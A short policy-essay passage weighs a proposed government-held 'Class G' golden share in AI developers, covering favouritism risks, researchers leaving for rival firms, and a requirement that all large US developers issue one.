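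R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that government ownership of technology companies reliably produces stagnation and cronyism. The Class G share has no economic value, so its holder has no financial reason to protect the company, but an agency could still favour a developer by approving its models faster than a rival's.

A share in only one developer would also push dangerous work towards the others. If the agency refused to let the company train a system, the company's researchers could leave and build it for a competitor that had not issued a Class G share. Congress could require every American developer above a certain size to issue the same share, and have one agency hold them all. That would remove most of the advantage of moving and make favouritism easier to spot. It would not bind foreign developers or anyone working with weights that are already public.
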